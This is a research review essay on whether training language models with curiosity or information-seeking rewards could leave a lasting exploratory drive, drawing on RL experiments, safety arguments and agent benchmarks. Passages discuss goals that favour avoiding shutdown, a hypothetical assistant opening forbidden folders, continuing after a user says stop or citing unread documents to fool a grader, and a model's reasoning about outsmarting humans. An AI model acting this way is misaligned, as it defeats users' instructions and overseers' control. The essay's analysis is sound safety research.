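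The numbers ω and α set the strength of the bonus, and κ limits its size. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, with κ = 2 and ω = α = 1. The bonus is then at most 0.5. A correct answer gets 1.2 if B is 0.2 and 1.5 if B is 0.8, while a wrong one gets −0.8 or −0.5 for the same values of B. A wrong answer therefore always scores below a correct one, however unusual it is. If wrong answers scored 0, their cap would also be 0, so they would get no bonus for novelty.

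When Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, adding the bonus raised average accuracy on four sets of maths problems from 48.2% to 50.6%, but only when they reduced the bonus during training. A bonus of constant strength left accuracy at 48.2%. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early on and then removed it abruptly, so the last part of training rewarded only correct answers.

The bonus encourages varied answers rather than learning about the world. A model solving a maths problem this way makes no new observation, and it could earn the bonus by using an unusual method to reach an answer it already knew. The bonus may still indirectly help the model notice gaps. Under ordinary training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones. With the bonus, its wrong answers still had higher perplexity than its correct ones, so its confidence partly indicated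 whether it was right.

Another version of the method comes closer to rewarding uncertainty the model could resolve. Dai and colleagues trained several predictors to estimate, from a partly written answer, how much reward the finished answer would get. They gave the model a bonus where the predictors disagreed, which tends to happen with unfamiliar lines of reasoning. With 16 predictors, average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.6%. The disagreement shrank as similar reasoning recurred during training, so the bonus fades on its own.

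In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a similar bonus without an answer key. Their main reward compares several attempts at a problem and checks whether the intermediate steps of each attempt already point to its own final answer. The attempts must differ for this comparison to work, so they added a reward for improbable steps, minus a penalty that keeps a few very rare words from dominating. On a standard set of maths problems, a small Llama model trained this way scored 51.2%, against 51.8% for one trained with correct answers. Their method has no correctness reward to cap the bonus, so a model can receive it for a novel answer that is wrong.

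### Problems at the edge of ability

A model learns little from problems it always solves or never solves. Tajwar and colleagues therefore used a separate algorithm to choose the practice tasks, and the model received no reward for the selection. The algorithm favoured groups of tasks in which the model's results varied most relative to their average. After three rounds of training on the game Twenty Questions, the model's success rate was 1.4 percentage points higher than with random selection.

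Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, rewarded the model for choosing. One language model both writes programming problems and solves them, starting from a single trivial example. Each problem hides one part of a program, its input or its output, and the model has to work out that part from the rest. Python runs the code to check the answer, so the method needs no problems written by people. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. To score a new problem, the system has the model attempt it several times:

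proposer's reward = 0 if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds; otherwise 1 − success rate

With eight attempts, the rewards for some possible results are:

| Attempts solved | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's reward | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

The reward is highest for the hardest problems that the model still solves occasionally, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Unlike a learning-progress reward, it does not depend on whether the model improves with practice. Suppose a problem asks for the last digit of a calculation too long for the model to follow. If the model guessed correctly in one of eight attempts, the proposer would earn 0.875, even though the model might learn nothing by practising. Zhao and colleagues excluded programs with random outputs, which removes the simplest version of the noisy television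 problem but would not exclude a calculation like this.

The proposer's programs were on average slightly more convoluted than the solver's programs for the same functions, which is weak evidence that the proposer made problems harder by making them messier.

Even so, the training raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score from 23.9% to 39.1% across six maths benchmarks, and from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding. However, rewarding the model for good problems accounted for only a small part of the gain. In a comparison using a related model, the full method averaged 46.8% overall. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer to work from its prompt, the average was 45.4%. When they trained both but stopped showing the proposer earlier problems to differ from, it was 43.8%. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on training the model to look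 for its own limits.

The version trained from Llama 3.1 8B occasionally produced disturbing reasoning. In one example, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and recommended further study. A model rewarded for posing problems that its solver often fails could pick up language about outsmarting from the task. A few strange passages from one small model are weak evidence of a lasting goal, and the quoted passage doesn't mention wanting to learn.

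### Surprise outside the language model

In *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025), a curiosity reward trains a small network separate from the language model. The language model predicts what will happen next in a text game about growing plants and animals, using a list of written rules in its prompt. The small network chooses the actions, and its reward is the surprisal of each result under those predictions. A second copy of the language model then revises the rules to fit the results, and the cycle repeats 400 times. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

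Levy and colleagues scored the improvement in predictions on a scale where 0 means no better than having no rules and 1 means perfect predictions from the start. For events in which a plant grows, random exploration scored 0.34 and surprisal 0.62. A reward for learning progress scored −0.07, worse than no rules, because the small network spent its time on simple movements. Surprisal beat learning progress, the reverse of what the noisy-television problem might suggest, but the game favours surprisal. It has no noise to get stuck on, and its more complicated events have longer descriptions, which are harder for the language model to predict. Learning progress was also noisy when measured one event at a time.

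The language model gained only the list of rules, and when Levy and colleagues changed the wording of the game's descriptions, the rules no longer helped it predict growth. Only the small network could have acquired a preference for surprise through training. The whole system would look like an agent that seeks out what it can't predict, but the language model wouldn't have that tendency if someone used it elsewhere.

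### Who would earn reward for useless information

Tests on unseen games and chores measure whether a skill transfers. No known study has compared what a model will give up for useless information before and after training with any of these methods. The rewards do differ in how plausibly they could teach a preference for it directly:

| What earns reward | Does information pay when it doesn't help the task? | Has anyone tested for a leftover preference? |
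|---|---|---|
| Success at tasks with something hidden (Tajwar and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues) | No. Wasted turns or attempts make a high score less likely. | No known test; both teams tested skill on unseen tasks |
| Correct answers, less a charge for unneeded searches (Tang and colleagues) | No. It lowers the reward. | No known test; the team measured searching on question sets |
| Correct answers, plus a capped bonus for unusual text (Dai and colleagues) | No. The bonus depends on the model's wording, not on what it learns. | No known test |
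| Agreement within its own reasoning, plus a bonus for unusual text (Zhang and colleagues) | No, though unusual wording can pay even when the answer is wrong. | No known test |
| Posing problems the model sometimes solves (Zhao and colleagues) | Partly. A problem can pay without serving any outside task, but the reward is for difficulty, not for what the model learns. | No known test; the team tested maths and coding skill |
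| Observations the language model predicted badly (Levy and colleagues) | Yes. The game sets no other task. | No known test; only the small network received this reward |

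## Why such training might, or might not, leave a lasting drive

Without a direct test of whether such training leaves a lasting drive, people on both sides argue from more general ideas. Some consider what a very capable mind would need, and others consider what helps a learner with limited abilities. They disagree less than they appear to, because they are often talking about different agents at different stages of training.

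### Seeking information without being curious

In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the basic case against assuming an exploratory drive. He grants that an AI will have to notice and investigate surprises to achieve anything difficult. People do this out of curiosity, but an AI could do it in some other way, without wanting knowledge for its own sake. Soares makes the same point about survival. A robot can't fetch the coffee if a truck hits it, and a robot that works this out will stay out of the truck's path without fearing death.

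The inference seems correct as a matter of logic, but Soares himself says that an AI might still develop something like a human drive.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the website of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that a superintelligence would most likely seek information only by estimating its value. The essay argues that this method is the most efficient and never wastes effort on useless puzzles. The claim depends on the superintelligence making good estimates, but some discoveries pay off in ways nobody could foresee. A curious person might dig at an odd patch of ground for no particular reason and find buried treasure, while a calculating agent would presumably walk past.

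The essay replies that an agent can learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to lead to something valuable, and set aside resources to investigate them. Suppose one discoloured patch in 200 hides treasure worth 500. Digging is then worth 500 ÷ 200 = 2.5 on average, so an agent that cares only about treasure will dig whenever digging costs less than 2.5, even if it has no idea what it will find.

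This answers the objection, but it also makes a drive harder to detect. The treasure hunter will dig up 199 empty patches for every one that holds treasure, and an onlooker could easily mistake it for a curious agent. Information with no obvious use is therefore not enough for a test of curiosity, because an agent may seek it on the small chance that it turns out to be useful.

The essay adds that an AI which started out with a curiosity drive might replace it with the calculation. A chess player protects pawns when that helps to win, and would gain nothing by becoming fond of them. This fits awkwardly with the essay's argument that an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes would refuse to become a seeker of happiness, because the change would lead to fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted discoveries for their own sake would refuse to stop wanting them,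 because it would then make fewer. The essay does distinguish having a drive from endorsing it, as a person may have a craving they would like to lose. So the replacement argument works if the AI can alter itself and its curiosity resembles a craving, but not if discovery is a final goal that the AI endorses.

The If Anyone Builds It essay also concedes that language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their final goals, as humans did. It describes an imaginary AI with 200 strange wants, one of which is a liking for code that uses memory elegantly. Gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training) built in this liking when it served another purpose, which the AI has since outgrown. A liking for closing knowledge gaps could be built in the same way, which is the case for an exploratory drive. Someone could therefore accept everything the essay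 argues about superintelligence and still expect such a drive in the next search agent.

### When searching pays well enough to learn

The writer Gwern Branwen considers the question in terms of training in a long comment under Soares's post. The same text is on his own website as *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. He starts from the hypothesis in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and Precup, 2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. On this view, training produces curiosity where curiosity raises reward and not elsewhere.

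Gwern lists the conditions that must hold for curiosity to raise reward. The environment must contain novelty that the agent can't prepare for in advance, but not so much that learning becomes worthless. The agent must be able to turn what it learns into reward, remember it, and live long enough to gain more reward than it gave up while learning. If any of these conditions is missing, he expects no curiosity to emerge.

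Several kinds of gap-filling training meet these conditions by design. Tajwar and colleagues' games hide something new each time, and the model wins by finding it. In Jiang and colleagues' meta-reinforcement learning, written reflections give the model a memory, and the three attempts serve as its "lifetime". The discount factor plays the role of lifespan in Gwern's conditions, because a low one leaves the model little reason to explore for the sake of a later attempt.

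He also gives reasons why an artificial system might need less curiosity than an animal. Robots with identical weights can pool their experience, so no single robot has to last long enough to benefit from what it learned. Recordings of people already contain a vast number of experiments, including foolish ones. A developer could even give each robot a different hypothesis to act on until it succeeds or fails, so that the fleet explores thoroughly even though each robot single-mindedly pursues one hypothesis.

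Language models benefit from some pooled experience, since they start with an enormous amount of human text and every copy has the same weights. This saves them from having to discover how the world works by trial and error. It does much less to reduce their need to look things up, because a model asked about a file written this morning still has to open it.

Gwern's conditions help predict when a model will learn to seek information but, as he acknowledges, not whether it will value information for its own sake. An agent trained across many simulated worlds until it acts optimally may look curious to a naive observer but place no intrinsic value on information, and it won't investigate in some cases where the observer expects it to. This depends heavily on the agent acting optimally. An agent that misjudges which searches are worthwhile might do better with a drive to explore, which an agent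 with perfect judgment wouldn't need.

The conditions also concern what training produces, and a finished model may be used in a very different setting. If its weights no longer change, a habit of searching that it learned where searching was rewarded will remain where it isn't. The habit is less secure while a model is still training. *Value Internalization* (2024) starts from the observation that behaviour learned through reinforcement soon dies out when the rewards disappear. Human learners are an exception, and the paper proposes that a child builds an internal model of a caregiver's rewards and uses it to keep learning after the caregiver stops giving them. A language model that had built something similar might keep seeking information through further training that didn't reward searching. That would be much better evidence of a lasting drive than a habit that persists in frozen weights.

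### What helps a limited learner

*Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, points out that a reward can both evaluate how well an agent has done and guide the agent while it learns or plans. Developers usually use one reward for both. The best argument that training might leave a lasting drive is that an agent with limited abilities often does better with a separate reward to guide it.

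Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this precise. They took a learning agent, a set of environments, and a fitness function F, which gives a score to everything the agent does in its lifetime. They then asked which reward function r the agent should learn from:

optimal reward = the r that gives the highest average F(h)

Here h is the history the agent produces while learning from r in an environment drawn from the set. The definition does not require r to resemble F.

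In their main example, an agent lives in a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, it has one step to eat before the food escapes, and the box then stays open for a while before closing again. Fitness goes up by one for each meal. In one version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and there is no food in the first 10,000, so nothing it does in that time can raise its fitness.

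The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. Under the best one, a hungry agent received a reward of −0.05 at most steps but only −0.01 when a box was half open, just after the agent opened it. Opening boxes was therefore slightly rewarding even when they were empty. The agent learned to open them during the first half of its life, when there was no food, and could eat at nearly its full rate as soon as food appeared. An agent with the best reward based on fitness alone had to start learning at step 10,000 that boxes lead to food.

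In a second experiment, fitness again came only from eating, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Every reward function that outperformed the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. Some other reward functions made drinking so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough. An internal reward for a useful means can therefore help a limited learner, but without careful balancing the learner may pursue the means at the expense of the goal.

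Singh and colleagues are generous in describing the box-opening as play and exploration, because the agent is rewarded for opening a box whether or not it learns anything. It keeps collecting the reward long after it knows exactly what boxes do. The search also considered only rewards that depended on hunger and the state of the boxes, so it could not have found a general preference for learning. The experiment shows that evolution, or a developer, could have good reason to make a means rewarding in itself. This is the first step towards a drive, but a liking for opening boxes is still far from a general desire for knowledge.

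Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, came closer to curiosity and also tested when the benefit disappears. Their agent was a simulated bird that hunted for worms in three dead-end corridors. Each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. In one experiment the bird could see a worm only when standing on it, and it didn't keep track of which corridors it had already checked. The designers wanted as many worms eaten as possible, and they allowed an internal reward of this form:

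internal reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second bracket is 0 if that was one step ago and 0.9 if it was ten steps ago. When b is positive, the bird gets reward for doing what it hasn't done lately. The best values were 0.147 for a and 0.989 for b, so novelty had much more weight than food.

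| Agent | Worms eaten per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Limited bird, reward for eating only | 0.09 |
| Limited bird, best internal reward | 745 |
| Bird that tracks where the worm could be and plans accordingly | 1,153 |

With the designers' goal as its reward, the limited bird did far worse than one that moved at random. With a reward that was mostly for novelty, it reached about 65% of the rate of a bird without its limitations. The novelty reward never faded, because worms kept appearing in new places and looking again was always worthwhile.

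In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Reaching a worm took at most eight steps, so a bird that planned eight or more steps ahead behaved optimally with the designers' own reward, and no internal reward could improve on that. A bird that couldn't plan at all didn't benefit from an internal reward either. The novelty reward helped birds between these extremes, in some cases as much as two additional steps of planning would have.

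These results partly support both sides. A novelty drive can greatly help an agent that can't work out where to look, but it stops helping once the agent can, as Soares would expect. A language-model agent falls between the bird that can't plan and the one that plans perfectly. It plans far better than the first, but it forgets what drops out of its context and often misjudges whether another search would help. How close it comes to either bird probably depends on the task.

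A limited agent doesn't always need curiosity, though. In a third environment, two squares in a dark room looked identical to the bird, and its model of the world couldn't represent them properly. The best internal reward included a large penalty for places the bird predicted badly and a small bonus for actions it had seldom tried. With that reward, the bird avoided the room and ate 895 worms per 10,000 steps, compared with 138 under the designers' reward and about 903 for the best route. A surprisal reward would have encouraged it to enter the room. So even if training gives limited models internal preferences that compensate for their weaknesses, some of these could be aversions to what they predict badly.

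These experiments also differ from the usual training of language models. Singh, Sorg and their colleagues searched through reward functions and kept the best, whereas a company training a search agent normally fixes the reward and lets the algorithm adjust the model. The argument applies to language models only if training builds something inside the model that works like the bird's novelty reward. This is most likely in meta-reinforcement learning, because training there shapes a model that itself learns within each task. But training could equally produce a few rough rules about when to search, without any internal reward for what the search finds.

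### When developers supply the drive

In Singh and colleagues' account, evolution finds the internal reward, whereas Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI built on principles similar to the brain's, expects developers to write it. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch and a small part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that steers the learning with innate signals, including rewards. Byrnes lists a curiosity drive, with a question mark, among the things the steering part may need to supply for general intelligence, and assumes that future AIs will need one too "or else they just won't work".

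Byrnes thinks the need for such a drive is temporary. An AI with no knowledge of the world can't work out which information would be useful, so something has to push it towards learning. Later, an AI trying to invent a better solar cell can look for surprises because it has learned that this helps with inventions. Byrnes thinks developers could probably turn the drive off by then. His disagreement with Soares is narrow. Both think a capable AI can seek information purely as a means, but Byrnes adds that a learner may need a drive to become that capable.

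In a comment on a related discussion, he argues that the same drive makes alignment worse, because the AI becomes less likely to want what people want. An AI that is curious for its own sake may satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things humans value. His example is a man in a burning house. He wants the AI to consider every way of getting the man out, but not to hesitate because it would be interesting to see how people behave when on fire.

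The evidence that learners need a curiosity reward is mixed. Burda and colleagues' maze agents never found the goal without one. But *Redeeming intrinsic rewards via constrained optimization* cites a study in which intrinsic rewards did not consistently outperform simple strategies, such as acting at random a small part of the time, across Atari games. The need seems greatest where task reward is rare and the agent starts with no prior training. A language model learns a great deal from human text before its reinforcement learning begins, so by then it is past much of the stage that worries Byrnes. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he explains that his research is instead about reinforcement learning agents like the ones that learned Atari and Go, and that he is in a minority who expect the field to return to them.

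The premise that a curiosity reward can pull an agent away from its task has better evidence, at least in games. Besides the noisy television, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) mentions a behaviour known as "dancing with skulls", in which agents with a novelty bonus seek out danger in the game Montezuma's Revenge. They did this because the bonus had changed which strategy earned the most reward. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell work out when an added reward can mislead a learner, and they identify a class of rewards that leaves the best strategy unchanged. The simplest kind gives an agent points for reaching a promising position and takes the same points back when it leaves, so the bonus alone can't make one route better than another.

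Byrnes's argument also assumes that an AI will come to want what its reward function favours. He qualifies this by treating innate drives as part of the reward function, and explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, as the product of a complicated interaction between those drives and what the learner knows. A curiosity term in the reward makes a goal of learning more likely, but doesn't directly give the model that goal.

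### Many goals fit the same training

Training can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour in training, so it is uncertain which goal a model will learn from a given reward. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) calls the goals that remain possible the training-compatible goal set. It represents a goal as a list of values, one for each situation the agent might be in. A goal belongs to the set if the action the agent takes in every situation it met in training is the best one according to that goal.

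One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent could earn the reward by aiming for either the coin or the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The reward was correct every time the agent received it, so the failure didn't come from a faulty reward.

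Krakovna and Kramár use the set of training-compatible goals to prove a result about shutdown. Suppose an agent in a situation unlike any in training can either shut down or go to any of nine states that it can keep returning to. The agent can shut down only once but can visit the other states repeatedly, so a compatible goal that favours shutdown must value it more than any of the nine. Swapping the value of shutdown with the value of one of the nine gives a goal that favours staying on. The new goal is still compatible, because none of these states occurred in training. There are nine such swaps, so for each compatible goal that favours shutdown there are at least nine that don't. At least 90% of the compatible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, and with n such states the share is at least n/(n + 1).

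This result depends on several stated assumptions, so it doesn't mean that a real model has a 90% chance of resisting shutdown. They include that the agent learns a goal at all, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, that the agent cares nearly as much about the distant future as about the present, and that it can't get back from the new situation to any it met in training. The random choice is especially doubtful. Training starts from particular weights and changes them step by step, so some compatible goals are much easier to reach than others, and counting the goals can't show which. A language model that has already learned to follow instructions may need only a small adjustment to apply that to search tasks, while a new taste for discovery might need a larger one. But the taste for discovery might instead need less adjustment, since human text is full of curious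 people.

The basic point does not depend on those assumptions. If the training tasks never include an irrelevant knowledge gap, the reward does not directly indicate how the model should treat one.

### Four goals with the same score

Imagine training an assistant to answer questions from a collection of documents. Each question depends on one fact that the assistant doesn't know but that is in a document it is allowed to open. The assistant gets 1 point if its answer is correct and the document it cites supports the answer. The grader never makes a mistake. The assistant gets the next question, which depends on a new fact, only after it answers correctly.

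An assistant that searches, reads and answers will get every point. It could do so with any of these goals:

- answer the user correctly
- close any gap it notices
- lower its own uncertainty
- satisfy the grader that the gap is closed

With the second or third goal, the assistant still has a reason to answer properly, because answering properly gets it to the next thing it doesn't know. After 1,000 questions it has 1,000 points whichever of the four goals it has, and all four would have led to the same action at every step.

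Four new situations could then arise in use. While looking up a train time, the assistant might see an unexplained abbreviation unrelated to the question. The fact it is looking for might be in a folder it has been told not to open. The user might withdraw the question halfway through the search. Or the assistant might remember the answer and be fairly sure of it, but not have checked.

| Goal | Gap is irrelevant | Access is forbidden | User says stop | Answer known but unverified |
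|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the user correctly | Ignores it | Has a reason to open the folder if the answer depends on it | Stops, because there is no question left to answer | Checks only if a mistake is likely enough to justify the time |
| Close any gap it notices | Looks it up | Has a reason to open the folder whether or not the answer depends on it | Has a reason to finish the search first | Answers immediately, because it sees no gap |
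| Lower its own uncertainty | Looks it up if it can't already guess the meaning | Has a reason to open the folder, especially if it can't guess the contents | Has a reason to continue while it is unsure | Checks, and may continue after the answer is safe enough to use |
| Satisfy the grader that the gap is closed | Ignores it unless the grader would give credit for it | Has a reason to open the folder if the grader wouldn't object | Stops if the grader will no longer score the question | Cites a document that will convince the grader, perhaps without reading it |

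The column on forbidden access is less informative than it looks, because even the assistant that only wants to answer correctly has a reason to open the folder. None of the four goals includes respecting prohibitions, and the training didn't require it. If a real agent opened a forbidden file that contained the answer, this would be a serious failure but poor evidence of curiosity. It would be much better evidence if the agent knew the file was irrelevant and opened it anyway.

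The irrelevant gap most clearly separates the first goal from the second and third, provided that looking up the missing information has some disadvantage for the assistant. The second and third are the hardest to tell apart, and they differ most clearly when the assistant already has a probable answer. Separating the first goal from the fourth requires a grader that can be fooled. An experimenter would need more than one of these situations to identify the assistant's goal.

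Real models may also be less tidy than this. An assistant could want mainly to answer correctly, with a slight liking for closing gaps, and still get all 1,000 points as long as the liking never changed what it did. It would look up the abbreviation when that took one step and ignore it when it took twenty. Or it might have no goal, only habits that each apply to certain kinds of prompt. In that case, how it treats the abbreviation might be a poor guide to how it would treat the withdrawn question.

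### Which premises are empirical

A model can seek information without having a drive to do so, as Soares says, and a training record can be consistent with more than one goal. These two premises don't need an experiment, but most of the remaining disagreement is about facts that researchers could check.

One open question is which of the compatible goals training tends to produce. A team could train 20 copies of the assistant with different random seeds and put each of them in the four situations. If 18 copies ignored the abbreviation and two looked it up despite the downside, then training strongly favours some goals over others, and counting the possible goals would not reliably predict the result. If the copies divided more evenly, developers couldn't infer a model's goal from its training score, even with a perfect grader.

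Another question is whether models acquire drives because drives compensate for poor judgement. Sorg and colleagues' results suggest that, if training produces such drives on its own, moderately capable models should be the most willing to give up reward for useless information. This willingness should fall as models get better at judging when a search will help. If the most capable models give up just as much reward, the drive is probably a leftover of training that no longer helps them, like the imaginary AI's liking for elegant code.

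Byrnes's two claims, about whether a curiosity reward is necessary and whether it is harmful, need separate tests because one could be true without the other. A developer could train one model with the reward and one without it until both are equally good at the task, then compare how much training each needed. That would show how much the reward helped. To test for a lasting drive, the developer could then give both models the same knowledge gaps that are irrelevant to the task, with no curiosity reward and a penalty for every search.

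## Tests of curiosity in current language models

No known study has made that comparison. Researchers have instead tested finished models, usually without control over how developers trained them. Their experiments measure different things, so the results can look contradictory. In one experiment, agents ignored files that contained the complete solution to their task. In another, agents with no task spent 30 hours climbing hills, building towers and testing how high they could throw a block. Most of the experiments are better evidence of whether a model notices a knowledge gap than of whether it wants to close one.

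### Five requirements and four tests

Amayuelas and colleagues, who define curiosity by how a system makes and improves predictions, list five requirements. The first four apply to an agent that investigates a subject someone has assigned to it. The fifth applies to open-ended work, where the agent must also choose what is worth investigating, for example by proposing its own problem or its own measure of success. They suggest behavioural tests for the first four:

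| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Predict how the surroundings respond to its actions | The agent predicts the result of an action, and the experimenter compares the prediction with what happens |
| Improve the predictions from what it observes | After some observations, its error on new cases falls more than that of a copy that didn't receive them |
| Choose actions for what they will teach | Among actions about equally useful for the task, it prefers the more informative one, and the preference disappears when the experimenter removes the intrinsic signal |
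| Keep the improvement | Its accuracy survives the clearing of its working context if its stored notes remain, but not if the experimenter wipes the notes too |

The third test comes closest to detecting an exploratory drive, but it has two weaknesses. Because the actions are about equally useful, the agent gives up nothing by choosing the informative one, whereas the monkeys gave up juice to learn a gamble's outcome early. The test also depends on the experimenter being able to switch off whatever makes the agent prefer information. That is easy in Levy and colleagues' system, where a separate network receives the curiosity reward. But if training gave a language model a lasting drive, the preference would be built into the model's weights. It would remain after the reward stopped, and nobody could switch it off without first finding it.

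Amayuelas and colleagues claim that current agents explore only "stochastically", by varying what they sample from a fixed model. They base this claim on the published designs of particular systems. They are more cautious about systems where the relevant computation might happen inside the model. Until someone tests such a system, they argue, we can conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in it.

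One objection to this view is that language models already learn from what they observe, through in-context learning. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can meet their first two requirements, but argue that it doesn't meet the other two by itself. The model chooses its next action to complete the task, not for what it expects to learn, and it loses the improvement when the observations drop out of its context. They add that better prompts can't fix either problem, though a designer could build a curious system around in-context learning.

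The part about prompts seems too strong. A developer can tell an agent to run the experiment whose result it is least sure of and to write down what it finds. Whether the agent would do this well needs testing, and the island experiment below gives some evidence that it can.

### A solution in plain view

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents react to useful information they weren't looking for. They planted complete solutions in three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench, which has command-line jobs such as processing data or administering a system; SWE-Bench Verified, which has real bugs in software projects; and AppWorld, which has everyday tasks in simulated apps such as email and calendars. In the first two, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, it was a command described in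 the help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

The team counted a discovery when the solution appeared in the output of an agent's command, and an interaction when the agent ran any command that named the solution, even just to open the file. They tested gpt-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI), GLM-4.7, and versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that they had trained further, with ten attempts at each task.

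| Benchmark | Runs in which agents saw the solution | Runs in which agents interacted with it | Success of gpt-oss-120b without and with a planted solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5%, 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9%, 46.9% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% | 40.5%, 43.1% |

In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the description of the command in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 saw the solution in 78.6% of all runs and interacted with it in 49.9%, or about 63% of the runs where it saw the solution. For gpt-oss-120b, that share was 46%.

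Even these figures overstate how often the agents investigated unprompted. The Terminal-Bench prompt said they "must investigate every file you discovered", so an agent that opened the solution may only have been following instructions. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 23% of runs. An instruction to explore the environment raised this to 29%, and adding "Be curious", with a warning not to assume that the instructions gave the best approach, raised it to 30%. The instruction to investigate every file raised it to 37%, but in many runs the model still saw the file and did not investigate it.

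On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution more often as its reasoning effort increased, in 11% of runs at low effort, 28% at medium and 37% at high. At least part of the increase came from the model following up more of the solutions it discovered, with the share rising from 18% to 46%. On SWE-Bench Verified, interaction rose from under 1% to 17%, but in AppWorld it stayed near zero at every level.

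Giving some agents a dedicated file editor in addition to the command line had the opposite effect. The researchers tested this with two scaffolds, the programs that run a model in a loop and pass it the results of its actions. On SWE-Bench Verified, the editor reduced gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate from 16.0% to 8.4% in one scaffold and from 17.4% to 11.3% in the other. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with only a command line has to read files to orient itself, while one with an editor starts editing right away.

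They also conclude that the configurations with the most curiosity perform best on the original benchmarks, which is true of their prompts but not of their tools. Agents with the editor paid less attention to the planted solutions and solved more of the ordinary tasks, so a developer who chose tools by success rate alone would have picked the less curious agent.

### What fine-tuning changed

To test whether training affects this behaviour, the team fine-tuned Command A Reasoning on successful runs by gpt-oss-120b, keeping only the shortest one for each task. They trained one version on a broad mixture of command-line tasks and another only on AppWorld.

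On AppWorld, the specialised model solved 44.2% of tasks on a single attempt, compared with 34.5% for the broadly trained model. But it interacted with the planted solution in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the broadly trained model. Over ten attempts, the specialised model interacted with the planted solution at least once on 26.9% of tasks, and the broadly trained model did so on 41.5%. The broadly trained model also solved slightly more tasks over ten attempts. Engländer and colleagues infer that narrow training reduces curiosity and the variety of approaches a model tries.

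The Terminal-Bench results complicate this. The specialised model interacted with the solution in 40.8% of runs, compared with 50.3% for the broadly trained model, but it also saw the solution less often, in about 65% of runs rather than 80%. Both models therefore interacted with the solution in about 63% of the runs where they saw it. So on Terminal-Bench, narrow training seems to have reduced how much the model looked around without changing how it reacted to what it found.

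Specialisation doesn't always reduce interaction. A third version, trained on software repair, interacted with 21.5% of the solutions planted in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 14.8% for the version trained on command-line tasks. The evidence that narrow training reduces interaction therefore comes mainly from one dataset. The team also compared fine-tuned models with each other, because the model solved almost nothing when trained only on general tool use, so the experiment can't show whether any of the training made the model less curious.

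The models were also trained to imitate short, successful runs, not to find and fill knowledge gaps. Such runs contain few detours by design. Engländer and colleagues point out that each tool's output in these examples fits the plan, so the model learns to look for what it expects and gets no practice in noticing anything else. A search agent rewarded for finding what it set out to find could also miss what it didn't expect.

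The team also tried to train the missing behaviour. They selected runs that began with curious steps, removed and restored files partway through a task, and inserted bad steps for the model to recover from. None of these raised the interaction rate. This is some evidence that models don't easily learn a general habit of investigating surprises, at least from imitation.

### Did the agents think it would be cheating?

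The agents might have ignored the solutions because using them seemed like cheating, just as a person who found the answer key during an exam might leave it closed. In that case, the results would be evidence about the agents' scruples rather than their curiosity.

Engländer and colleagues also tested whether the agents ignored solutions because they suspected a trap. For each run in which an agent saw a solution but never used it, they had GLM-4.7 read what the agent wrote and did in the next three steps and sort the run into one of five categories. GLM-4.7 found no case of an agent rejecting a solution as a trap. On SWE-Bench Verified, more than 96% of these runs contained no mention of the solution. On Terminal-Bench, that was true of 50% of the runs by gpt-oss-120b and 76% of those by GLM-4.7. The team checked 50 classifications by hand and found the quoted evidence correct each time.

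No category covered agents that thought using the solution would be cheating. Such runs might have fallen under "prefers its own approach", which accounted for at most 4.9% of cases, or under mentioning the solution without planning to investigate it, which accounted for 45% of the Terminal-Bench cases for gpt-oss-120b. The written reasoning may also omit something that influenced the model. The prompt included the instruction "You must complete the task all by yourself", which meant without asking the user for help, but a cautious model could have taken it to rule out using a ready-made answer.

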